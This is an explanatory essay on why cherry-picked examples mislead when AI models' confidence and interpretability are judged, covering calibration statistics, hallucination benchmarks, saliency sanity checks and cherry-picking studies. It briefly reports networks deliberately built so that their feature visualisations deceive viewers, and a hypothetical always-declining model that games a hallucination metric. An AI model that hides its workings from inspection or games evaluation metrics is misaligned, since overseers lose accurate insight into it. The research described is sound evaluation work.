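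Ilia and Aziz also found a weakness in those statistics. Calculating AUROC requires deciding which answers are right, and in 61 of the 67 papers a program made that decision, either another language model or a formula that compares wordings. Only 14 of those 61 papers checked the program against human judgements. Ilia and Aziz ranked seven uncertainty measures on 12 combinations of models and question sets. In nine of the combinations, the measure that was best by human judgement fell to between fourth and sixth place on average when the automatic judge was poor. With a good judge, it stayed near the top. Researchers who report AUROC instead of hand-picked examples still have to show that they graded the answers correctly.

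*Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation* (Ziaee and Ovens, 2026) recommends that every study still include a spatial or visual assessment, along with at least one calibration measure and one measure of how well uncertainty identifies errors. Most of the 130 papers that Lambert and colleagues reviewed would not meet that standard.

A model can be sound even if its paper falls short of a reporting standard. Some of the 44 papers under qualitative assessment may describe well-calibrated models whose authors never measured the calibration, and some of the 22 under calibration may report that it was poor. A survey of practice counts only what authors published, so finding out whether the models' confidence was sound would require running the missing tests.

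Knowing how common a habit is helps in interpreting a single paper. If many authors in a field leave out calibration statistics by custom, a reader can infer little from an omission about whether a particular author had a bad result to hide. An omission is more suspicious in a field where nearly everyone reports them. In either case, the reader still lacks the evidence the statistics would have provided.

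### One unanswered olympiad problem

Examples also shape public opinion about AI models, often without any statistics. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It gave no answer to the sixth, which was the hardest. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI was pleased that the model had declined to answer instead of inventing a solution.

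Brown also described a Stanford mathematics professor who had been asking for about a year whether OpenAI's models could solve a particular research problem. Brown ran each new reasoning model on it and sent the professor the output, which was always wrong. The olympiad model couldn't solve the problem either, "but at least this time it recognizes that it can't solve it".

Neither example was hand-picked like the pictures in a showcase, since nobody searched thousands of answers for a graceful refusal. The contest's organisers set the six problems, and OpenAI reported the result for all of them. The professor had chosen the research problem long before the model existed. Some selection is still possible, because OpenAI decided to publicise the contest after learning how the model had done, and Brown could choose which anecdotes to tell.

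The contest included only one problem that the model couldn't solve, so it tested only once whether the model would decline such a problem. A model that always declines problems it can't solve would be certain to decline the sixth, while one that could solve the same five but declined one of the six at random would have a one in six chance of doing so. The result therefore favours the first model by 6 to 1, which is moderate evidence on Jeffreys's scale and much stronger than a typical showcase. But a model that declines half of the problems it can't solve would also decline the sixth half the time, so the result favours the first model over this one by only 2 to 1. One refusal is decent evidence that the model's abstentions aren't random, but weak evidence that it usually declines problems it can't solve.

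It is also unclear what an abstention means. A model that gave up after a set time would probably have left the hardest problem blank too. The Decoder describes a similar disagreement over an Apple study in which reasoning models stopped early on difficult puzzles. Apple's researchers treated this as a simple failure, while a Spanish team argued that the models had learned to stop when they could get no further.

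### A screenshot and 6,000 questions

Another example from 2025 is a widely shared screenshot of GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, answering a question with "I don't know — and I can't reliably find out." Admirers took it as a sign that the model had learned to admit ignorance.

Nobody knows how many conversations the screenshot was picked from. If a model admitted ignorance only once in 100,000 conversations, a million conversations would still produce about ten such screenshots. A count of all GPT-5's responses to a fixed set of questions is a better guide to what it usually did.

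Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) provide such a count in *AA-Omniscience*. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Their benchmark has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models must answer from memory, without web search, and are told to be clear if they don't know, because this is better than giving a wrong answer.

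A second model grades each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke in a particular unit, to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partly right, "28.0" is wrong, and "I'm not certain of the exact value" counts as not attempted.

GPT-5, at its "high" reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly, which tied for the best result among the 36 models tested. Its hallucination rate was 81%. Jackson and colleagues define this as

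hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

The denominator is the number of responses that were not fully correct. For GPT-5 that was 61% of all responses, and 81% of those were wrong, which is about 49% of the total. Out of 6,000 questions, GPT-5 therefore got about 2,340 right and 2,960 wrong. It declined to answer the other 700 or so or got them partly right, so hundreds of replies may have been like the one in the screenshot. But when GPT-5 did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about four times in five, despite an explicit instruction to admit when it didn't know.

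The comparison has limits because GPT-5 could search the web in ordinary use, and the benchmark deliberately used questions that only an expert could answer, selected after trials on leading models. Most users would therefore have seen an error rate much lower than 49%. But admitting ignorance matters most on hard questions, and the same rules applied to every model.

### Why a cautious model can look good

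The hallucination rate leaves out right answers, so a model can get a low rate while knowing very little. A weak model might answer 5% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly and decline the rest. Its rate is 5 ÷ 95, or about 5%. A much better-informed model might get 80% right and 10% wrong and decline 10%. Its rate is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%, although it gives 16 times as many right answers as the weak model.

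The rate also doesn't show when a model is too cautious. If a model declines a question it would have answered correctly, the refusal is counted in the denominator and lowers the rate. The rate therefore doesn't measure calibration. By itself it doesn't measure discrimination either, which would require comparing abstentions on questions the model could have answered with abstentions on those it couldn't.

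Jackson and colleagues combine knowledge and caution in an index, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table shows the results for four of the models and for a hypothetical one that declines every question. Some entries were calculated from the published figures and may be off by about a point.

| Model (2025) | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Index |
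|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Declines everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, answered less than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but had a better index because it declined so often. Jackson and colleagues point out that the imaginary model would have had a perfect hallucination rate and come fourth out of 36 on the index. No real model declined as often as the imaginary one, and the highest rate was 58% of the questions.

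Models have improved much since then. In October 2026 the company released a version of the benchmark without the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 79% of answers right and an index of 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). These figures imply it gets about 12% of the questions wrong and its hallucination rate is still somewhat above half.

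Two other models, the Carbon and Argon versions of Google's Gemini 4, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%, and has only 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models generally recall more facts, so this small model probably has a low rate because it declines most questions.

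Whether such caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm errors do. In the index, one wrong answer cancels one right one. On the 2025 questions, GPT-5 scored worse than a model that never answered. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% right and about 12% wrong, so never answering would be better only if a wrong answer did more than six or seven times as much harm as a right one did good.

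## Experiments with selected results and with the people who read them

Surveys of published papers can't show how misleading the chosen examples were, because the papers omit the other results. To avoid this problem, some researchers have started with a complete set of results, chosen from it as a biased author would, and compared the selection with the whole set. Others have checked whether a persuasive picture still appears when the thing it supposedly illustrates is absent. Psychologists have studied how far people generalise from a single case.

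### A bad method that wins on all twenty data sets

The UCR Archive is a public collection of time series, which are measurements ordered in time, such as a heartbeat trace. Researchers use it to compare programs that sort the series in each data set into classes, and at least a thousand papers have used it. The simplest baseline compares a new series with every series in the training data and copies the label of the closest one. The closest series is usually the one with the smallest Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two series at each moment.

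*The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) includes a mock research report on a "novel FQT algorithm" that replaces this distance with another. The mock report compares the two distances on 20 data sets, and FQT has the lower error rate on every one. Here are five of the 20.

| Data set | Error with Euclidean distance | Error with FQT | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
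| Strawberry | 6.2% | 5.4% | 0.8 |
| ECG200 | 12.0% | 11.0% | 1.0 |
| Earthquakes | 32.6% | 30.1% | 2.5 |
| Herring | 48.4% | 42.2% | 6.2 |
| CBF | 14.8% | 8.0% | 6.8 |

The average reduction over all 20 is 2.7 points. The numbers in the mock report are all real. The report adds, truthfully, that both distances used the same training data, test data and classifier, so the new distance must be responsible for the improvement.

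FQT, or "first quarter truncation", throws away the first 25% of every series and calculates the ordinary Euclidean distance on the rest. Dau and colleagues, who run the archive, chose it because it is obviously not a clever idea. They had also tried it on all 85 data sets then in the archive. FQT won on 19 and lost or drew on 66, and its losses were generally larger than its wins. On the MedicalImages data set, the error rate rose by 23 points.

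FQT has 20 wins in the table but only 19 in the whole archive because the table counts any reduction in error as a win, while the full count requires a reduction of at least one point. Strawberry, at 0.8, falls short. The other 19 qualify, though ECG200 only just does. The table therefore contains every data set in the archive on which FQT won by a point or more, plus Strawberry. A random draw of 20 of the 85 data sets would be expected to include only four or five wins of that size.

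Some of the wins may be luck. The smallest data set in the archive has 30 test series, so a single series changes its error rate by 3.3 points, which is larger than 15 of the 20 reductions in the table. Other test sets are much larger, with up to 8,236 series, so those 15 reductions need not all be luck. But almost any change to a method will help on some data sets and hurt on others, so an author can make the change look like an improvement by reporting only the data sets where it helped.

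Readers might not be fooled by FQT if they knew that it deletes a quarter of the data. Dau and colleagues concede that a full paper would have had to explain the method, and that readers would have found it simple and unprincipled. But they argue that many other methods are "a lot worse on most, a little better on a few" and sound far more plausible. Readers of a showcase can't even use the description to spot a bad method, because a model's confidence sounds the same when described, whether it is informative or random.

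Dau and colleagues also quote real papers that reported results for 11, 22 or 48 of the data sets without explaining the choice. They don't accuse anyone of cheating, since there may have been an unstated reason unrelated to the results, but an outsider can't tell. From about 2006 to 2011, researchers had to pledge informally to test on the whole archive before they could get access to it, but some still reported only a few data sets.

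When authors give a reason for using only a subset of the data sets, it is often lack of space. Dau and colleagues reject this because one scatter plot can show any number of data sets. They accept some other reasons. For example, one group used 17 data sets with relatively few cases because its algorithm was slow. That choice may still favour some methods over others, but the group could make it before seeing any results.

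### How many forecasting methods can come first

The FQT demonstration concerns one bad method. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) examines how many well-known methods in a field could be made to look like the best. It compares seven classical statistical methods and six neural networks for forecasting time series such as monthly tourism or daily traffic. Researchers had reported many of these methods as best in class.

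Roque and colleagues ran the methods on 13 benchmark data sets (their table lists 14) and scored them by percentage error, the average gap between the forecast and the actual value, divided by the mean of the two. Then they ranked the methods on different subsets of the data sets and looked for the subsets where each method ranked highest. Papers that introduce forecasting methods typically use three to six data sets.

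| Data sets reported | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% (7 of 13) | 92% (12 of 13) |
| 4 | 46% (6 of 13) | 77% (10 of 13) |
| 6 | about 4 of 13 | 77% (10 of 13) |

The entry for first place with six data sets is an estimate based on Roque and colleagues' report that going from three data sets to six cuts the risk of wrongly naming a method as the best by about 40%. A fall from seven methods to four would fit that figure. When all 13 methods are ranked on the same data sets, without ties, only one (8%) can come first and three (23%) can be in the top three.

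A selective author could benefit most from the methods with the most uneven results. Two neural networks, Informer and TCN, ranked from first to last depending on the data set. Yet by choosing the data sets, an author could have presented Informer as the best method on as many as five of them, and TCN on as many as six. In those selections, both ranked above NHITS, a neural network that shared the best median rank over the full collection. The other method with that median rank, the classical method ETS, had steadier results, although it once ranked twelfth.

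The same should hold for confidence estimates. A model whose estimates are excellent on some kinds of photograph and useless on others can produce better hand-picked examples than a model whose estimates are fairly good on all of them.

Reporting more data sets protected readers in the forecasting study by Roque and colleagues, although it could make a false claim easier in Komiyama and Maehara's analysis. Komiyama and Maehara's result depends on a threshold for statistical significance, and a method that only needs to rank first doesn't have to meet one. The forecasting study also has a small pool, so six data sets are almost half of it. If Roque and colleagues had started with 100 data sets, going from three to six would probably have protected readers much less.

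The percentages describe what researchers could do, not what they have done. There are 715 ways to choose four data sets out of 13, and a method counts towards the 46% if it ranks first with at least one of those choices. Choosing four at random would produce a misleading winner less often than searching for the best four, but it would not remove the problem, because four data sets are few and the rankings vary so much.

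### Pictures that look right without a trained model

A picture can mislead even when nobody has hand-picked it. A saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a neural network's decision. If a network labels a photograph "bird" and the map highlights the bird's outline, the network seems to have based its label on the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned.

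They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until no learned layer was left. Full randomisation removes everything the network learned about birds, so a map that explains what it learned ought to change. Suppose a very simple model calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two inputs. A map based on the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each input, consists of the two weights, so it changes when they do.

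Maps based on the plain gradient and maps from a method called GradCAM changed. Maps from two other popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were random, on every network and data set tested.

With two other methods, the effect of randomisation was harder to see. In one example, the outline of a junco, a small bird, was still recognisable after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. But these maps also have signs, which distinguish pixels that count for the label from pixels that count against it. When the signs were included, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

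In another control, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, but did no better than guessing on new images. For a handwritten zero, the Guided Backpropagation map still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model or training data. Its output looked very similar to some of the maps. People expect a network to use the outlines of objects, so a map of outlines looks right to them. The insensitive methods are about as likely to produce a convincing map from an untrained network as from a trained one, so the likelihood ratio of such a map is close to 1.

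Example images drawn at random would have impressed and misled readers just as much. A fair selection rule prevents cherry-picking, but it doesn't help if the images would look good anyway.

Later researchers have disputed what the randomisation test proves about particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, shows that the outcome depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to name only one of them. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps were visibly different from those of a random network. Both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed this modified test.

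*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) describes the opposite failure. Maps of random noise score well on the test because any two of them differ, whether or not the weights have changed. An uninformative method can therefore pass, and the paper warns against accepting or rejecting a method on this test alone.

Both objections are good reasons not to reject Guided Backpropagation based on the 2018 results, but they rely on further controls, so they don't justify going back to judging maps by how they look. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image classifier and reports correlations between the maps before and after randomisation, alongside a few example pictures.

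### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a similar problem with examples of text. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, each the activation of one artificial neuron. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers often run many sentences through the model and read the ones that activate the neuron most strongly.

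Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top sentences for neuron 221 had different themes in three datasets. In questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, which alone would have suggested that the neuron detects questions about songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

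To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave two annotators sets of ten sentences from four collections totaling 624,712 sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of the 768 numbers), or ten random sentences. The annotators looked for a property that several sentences in a set shared, without knowing whether the set was random.

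| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Arbitrary mixtures of neurons produced patterns just as often as single neurons did, so a pattern among a neuron's top sentences is no evidence that the neuron itself is special. A comparison with random sentences alone would have made the neurons look meaningful. The patterns also changed with the collection of sentences, and each neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

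Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT giving similar sentences similar numbers, so that the most extreme sentences in any direction often resemble one another. Each data set also covers only a small and different part of the language. Annotator error contributes too. Both annotators saw patterns in 14% of the random sets, which shows how easily people find them. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied only 25 neurons, and they did find some words that became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. They advise testing an interpretation on several data sets.

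The top-ten rule is much better than hand-picking, because the reader knows the rule and the pool. It failed here because people drew conclusions about all sentences from a pool that contained only one kind. Examples of a model's confidence can mislead in the same way. Even examples drawn at random from clean photographs don't show how confident the model is in severe low light, where Ferdous's model was badly overconfident.

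Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with untrained models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, in the hope that each will have a recognisable meaning. An automatic system then wrote an explanation of each feature and scored how well the explanation fit. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained models and models with random weights.

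*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, reports more mixed results. Features from a trained model scored only slightly higher on automatic explanations than those from a random one, but significantly higher on most of the tests that use labelled data. The random model did better on one test, though the comparison may be misleading because it started from a much lower accuracy. Trained models evidently contain something that random ones lack, but a plausible explanation of a feature is a poor way to detect it.

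### The case against judging by eye

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that research into how neural networks work relies too heavily on examples that appeal to intuition. They use saliency maps and single neurons as case studies. In their view, researchers often assume that their methods reflect something real about the model and that individual examples represent the phenomenon they illustrate, but too seldom verify either assumption. Hand-picked examples used to support a model's uncertainty estimates depend on both assumptions, especially the second.

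Leavitt and Morcos argue that a researcher relying on visual inspection would have to look at far too many combinations of models, inputs and settings to establish that a phenomenon is robust. Anyone who looks at only some of them may pick cases that exaggerate a feature, "intentionally or unintentionally". What the researcher sees is open to interpretation, and they compare it to a Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in an inkblot. A striking graphic can also produce a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful.

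They borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár of a neuron that responds to images of random noise, like the static on an old television. A program that generates the neuron's "ideal" image may produce a plain grey square. Grey is the average of all possible static, but no actual static looks like it. A viewer who saw only the square would have a completely wrong idea of what activates the neuron.

Leavitt and Morcos consider intuition essential, but they want it to lead to claims that could turn out to be false. "The model knows when it does not know" is too vague to disprove, whereas a test could easily disprove the claim that "on photographs like these, at least 95% of the answers given with 99% confidence are right."

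Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose feature visualisations mislead the viewer. A feature visualisation is a computer-generated image that activates a chosen unit of a network as strongly as possible. They added a small circuit that distinguishes these images from real photographs, so a unit could respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. When they altered all the visualisations in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly identical visualisations, with no change in accuracy.

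Such tampering requires access to the model, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that it may rarely be a realistic threat. They therefore also examined networks that had not been tampered with. If a visualisation of "cat" explained how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. Instead, the networks processed the generated images along largely different paths. So an untampered visualisation may also be a poor guide to how a network processes real photographs.

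In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that newer methods that change something inside a model and observe the effect come closer to meeting Leavitt and Morcos's 2020 standard. These methods produce claims that are at least weakly or moderately falsifiable. Many still fall short, because the same intervention can affect several behaviours at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one.

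One of their examples resembles neuron 221. Researchers had used chat-formatted text to identify a feature associated with a model's refusal of requests, and the feature failed to generalise to ordinary web text. An intervention is stronger evidence than a picture, but researchers still have to test it on more than one kind of data.

### From accuracy and explanations to confidence

None of these experiments tested hand-picked examples of a model's confidence estimates, so their relevance depends on how closely they resemble that case. The data-set experiments are the closest. If an author claims that a new method improves calibration on 20 data sets, the FQT demonstration applies almost unchanged, because data sets can be selected in the same way whether the results are error rates or calibration errors.

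The problem is probably worse for a showcase of individual predictions than in those experiments. The result for a data set is an average over many cases, which limits how often a bad method can win. FQT won by a point or more on only 19 data sets. There are also usually far more individual predictions to choose from than the 13 or 85 data sets used there.

Explanations are a looser analogy, because there is usually nothing to check them against. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* notes that nobody knows what the "correct" saliency map is, so researchers rely on indirect controls such as random weights. Confidence can be compared with how often the answers are right, so researchers who offer only pictures of it have less excuse than those who offer only pictures of explanations.

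The analogy is closer for uncertainty maps, since an edge detector could also produce a sensible-looking one. Researchers could use Adebayo and colleagues' control and check whether a network with random weights gives a map that looks just as good. If it does, the map's appearance is no evidence that the network has learned where it is likely to be wrong.

### What readers make of a single case

Selected examples do harm mainly when readers fail to discount them properly, and a classic experiment suggests that people often fail to. In *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett, 1980), participants read about one welfare recipient. Half of them also received statistics indicating that this person had been on welfare for a typical length of time, while the other half received statistics indicating a much longer time than normal. The participants then gave their views of welfare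 recipients in general.

The story made people's attitudes towards welfare less positive. According to Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, a textbook summary of the data, this happened whether or not participants were told that the person was typical. The statistics made little or no difference.

This response may have been partly reasonable, because the statistics concerned time spent on welfare, and a person who is unusual in that respect could still be representative in others. An attitude also can't be right or wrong the way an estimate of a model's accuracy can. But people who took the statistics seriously should have generalised less from an atypical case than from a typical one, at least on matters related to how long people stay on welfare.

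People sometimes take into account how examples were chosen. In other experiments, participants learned that some animals had an unfamiliar property and judged which other animals would share it. They generalised fairly widely when someone had chosen the animals for their species and then discovered the property, but very narrowly when someone had chosen the animals because they had it. Generalising narrowly is roughly the right response to a showcase, but these participants had been told how the animals were chosen, and readers of a showcase usually aren't told how its examples were chosen.

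The most closely related experiments with AI concern explanations. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2017 study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues in which saliency maps didn't improve people's predictions of how a network would answer questions about images. In a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, saliency maps helped people only slightly in predicting a network's output on new images. Both results suggest that a picture can seem informative without helping people predict what a model will do. Neither study tested whether a flattering selection of maps misled anyone.

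No published experiment seems to directly measure how hand-picked examples change people's estimates of an AI system's accuracy, or of how far they can trust its confidence. A fairly simple experiment could use a model whose confidence is random, like the hypothetical model B. Researchers would show one group six hand-picked predictions, another group six chosen at random, and a third group the hand-picked predictions with a clear description of how they were chosen. All three groups would then estimate how often the model is right when its confidence is very high and when it is low.

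If the first group saw a much bigger difference between sure and unsure answers than the second, the showcase would have misled them. The third group would show whether disclosing the selection rule is enough to prevent this. The welfare experiment gives some reason to doubt that disclosure is enough, while the animal experiments give some reason for hope. Neither closely matches the case of an engineer or a doctor reading a technical paper, who may know more about the subject and also have statistics to consult.

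## What calibration and coverage statistics measure that examples cannot

An author can take most of the choice out of a showcase by selecting examples with a fixed rule. For instance, a gallery could show the ten most confident and ten least confident answers in the whole test set, whether they are right or wrong. Readers would know the pool and the selection rule, and the author couldn't leave out an embarrassing case at either end. But the gallery would still show only how the model ranks its answers by confidence.

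### Changing the numbers without changing the gallery

Suppose a calibrated model's confidence ranges from 50% to 99%. Someone then applies a strictly increasing transformation to its scores, which leaves 50% and 99% unchanged but raises 70% to 95% and 90% to 98%. Any answer that scored higher than another still does.

Suppose a model's confidence scores are adjusted without changing their order. A gallery of the ten most confident and ten least confident answers will contain the same twenty answers as before. If the adjustment leaves scores of 99% and 50% unchanged, and those are the scores of the top ten and bottom ten, the printed scores will be the same too. But the answers in between can become badly calibrated, with those given 95% confidence now right only 70% of the time.

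AUROC has the same limitation because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves this by looking at each pair of one right and one wrong answer. If the right answer had the higher confidence before an order-preserving transformation, it still does afterwards, so the share of correctly ordered pairs can't change. *Beyond ECE* (2026) notes that a correct ordering counts the same whether it was made with a confidence of 0.51 or 0.99.

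Real classifiers show nearly the same pattern. In *ECUAS$_n$*, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) measured several models before and after a standard correction of their probabilities. For VGG19, a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, the correction cut the calibration error from 0.050 to 0.013, while the AUROC fell from 0.921 to 0.918. The AUROC fell slightly because the correction adjusts the scores of all ten labels, which can reorder a few photographs. A gallery of the surest and least sure photographs would probably have looked much the same before and after.

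A model can also become more accurate while its probabilities get worse. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found this in the neural networks of the time, and traced it to changes in their size, design and training. The simplest remedy, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. It divides a network's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities.

For some purposes, confidence scores only need to rank cases correctly. If a hospital has time to double-check 50 scans a day, it can choose the 50 with the lowest confidence even if the scores aren't accurate probabilities. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC partly because language models' stated confidence is often on the wrong scale but may still rank answers well. But a doctor deciding whether a patient's risk justifies treatment needs the estimated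 risk itself to be accurate.

### Building a reliability diagram

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and uses three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points |
| 75% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 5 points |
| 50% | 100 | 30 | 30% | 20 points |

A reliability diagram plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. This model's three points all lie below it, so the model is overconfident at every level.

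Most models give many different confidence values, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 90% to 100%, and plot one point for each bin. Valdenegro-Toro warns that too few bins hide detail and too many leave some almost empty. One rule of thumb is to use the square root of the number of answers, or about 32 bins for 1,000 answers.

The expected calibration error summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the share of answers in each bin:

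0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5 points.

The maximum calibration error, which is the largest single gap, is 20 points.

An author could easily assemble a showcase from this model's 540 sure, correct answers and 70 unsure, wrong ones. The showcase would leave out the 60 wrong answers given with 95% confidence, which are more than a quarter of the model's errors. It would also leave out the correct answers given with 50% confidence, which would hide the model's worst fault. There are only 30 of these answers, and good calibration would require about 50.

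Some of these gaps are better established than others. A calibrated model would get about 570 of the 600 answers given at 95% confidence right, and chance alone would almost never reduce that to 540. At 50% confidence, its probability of getting 30 or fewer out of 100 right is about 1 in 25,000. But at 75% confidence, it would get 210 or fewer out of 300 right about 3% of the time. This five-point gap is weaker evidence than the one at 95% because it rests on half as many answers and outcomes vary more at 75%.

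Chance also tends to raise the overall figure, because gaps in either direction count as positive. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected calibration error of about 1.4 points on these 1,000 questions. The model's error of 6.5 points is well above that, but the difference between an error of 1 point and an error of 2 points would mean little.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

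The model in the table could reduce its calibration error to zero by giving every answer a confidence of 78%, its overall accuracy, but those confidences would not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also use proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score only to a forecaster who states the true probability.

The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. At 95% confidence, a right answer scores 0.05² = 0.0025 and a wrong one scores 0.95² = 0.9025.

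To see why the score is proper, suppose an answer has a probability q of being right and the model states a confidence of c. The expected score is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

The model can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when c equals q. If q is 0.7, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 95% gives about 0.27.

Without the square, the score would lose this property. The expected difference would be 0.42 for a model that stated 70% and only 0.30 for one that stated 100%, so a model would get a better score by exaggerating its confidence.

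The next table compares the model with three variations. In each, the answers are the same and only the confidence changes.

| Version | Confidence in the three groups | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95%, 75%, 50% | 6.5 points | 0.745 | 0.144 |
| Corrected | 90%, 70%, 30% | 0 | 0.745 | 0.138 |
| Inflated | 99%, 95%, 90% | 18.9 points | 0.745 | 0.198 |
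| Constant | 78%, 78%, 78% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.172 |

The original, corrected and inflated versions rank the answers in the same order, so they have the same AUROC and would produce the same gallery of examples, apart from any printed numbers. But the inflated version has a worse Brier score than the constant one, so a user who took its numbers literally would be better off using a single average for every answer.

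The original version is somewhat overconfident, so its calibration error is higher than the constant version's, but it has a better Brier score because it separates easy questions from hard ones. Valdenegro-Toro describes how a proper score splits into a calibration loss and a refinement loss. Of the original's score of 0.144, about 0.006 is calibration loss and 0.138 is refinement loss, which would remain even if every confidence value were corrected. Most of the loss therefore comes from the model's limited ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

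Proper scores can still rank two models differently. Estienne and colleagues consider a user who can accept an answer or reject it, for example by asking a person instead. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and a rejection carries a smaller one. The user accepts an answer if the stated chance of error is no higher than the penalty for rejecting it. Estienne and colleagues compute their score by averaging the user's penalties over many possible rejection penalties, and a setting called n determines how much weight goes to small rejection penalties.

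Before correction, VGG19 got about 6% of the photographs wrong and ResNet20, a much smaller network, about 7%, but VGG19 was more overconfident. With n = 1, VGG19 scored better (0.127 against 0.141). With n = 0, which penalises confident errors much more heavily, ResNet20 scored better (0.237 against 0.312). Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. They concede that their scores may not suit someone who plans to find a good cut-off by trial and doesn't need meaningful probabilities.

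### Measuring discrimination over a whole test set

The model's AUROC of 0.745 comes from comparing each of its 780 right answers with each of its 220 wrong ones. The right answer has higher confidence in 101,100 of these 171,600 pairs, and the two are tied in 53,400. Counting each tie as half gives 127,800, or 74.5% of the pairs.

A simpler statistic is a model's average confidence in its right answers minus its average confidence in its wrong ones. Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, calculated it for 13 language models on four sets of questions. Each model wrote two solutions to a problem, chose the better one and stated its confidence in that choice. Three other models then voted on which solution was better.

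Over 17,420 choices, average confidence was only half a percentage point higher when the model agreed with the three judges' vote than when it disagreed. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and question set, confidence was higher when the model disagreed. The judges were unanimous on only 53% to 75% of the questions, so mistaken verdicts may have hidden part of a real difference. Most of the models were small, and the results don't describe the best models of 2026.

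The method that best ranks a model's answers by how likely they are to be wrong may not be the best calibrated. Camarasa, Bos and colleagues (2021), in *A Quantitative Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Maps Applied to Multi-Class Segmentation*, used 144 different settings of a network to compare formulas for mapping its uncertainty about the outline of the carotid artery in MRI scans. When the maps covered one type of tissue at a time, one formula was best at ranking errors above correct predictions and another was the best calibrated. A researcher who reported only one of these properties could therefore recommend the wrong formula to someone who needed the other.

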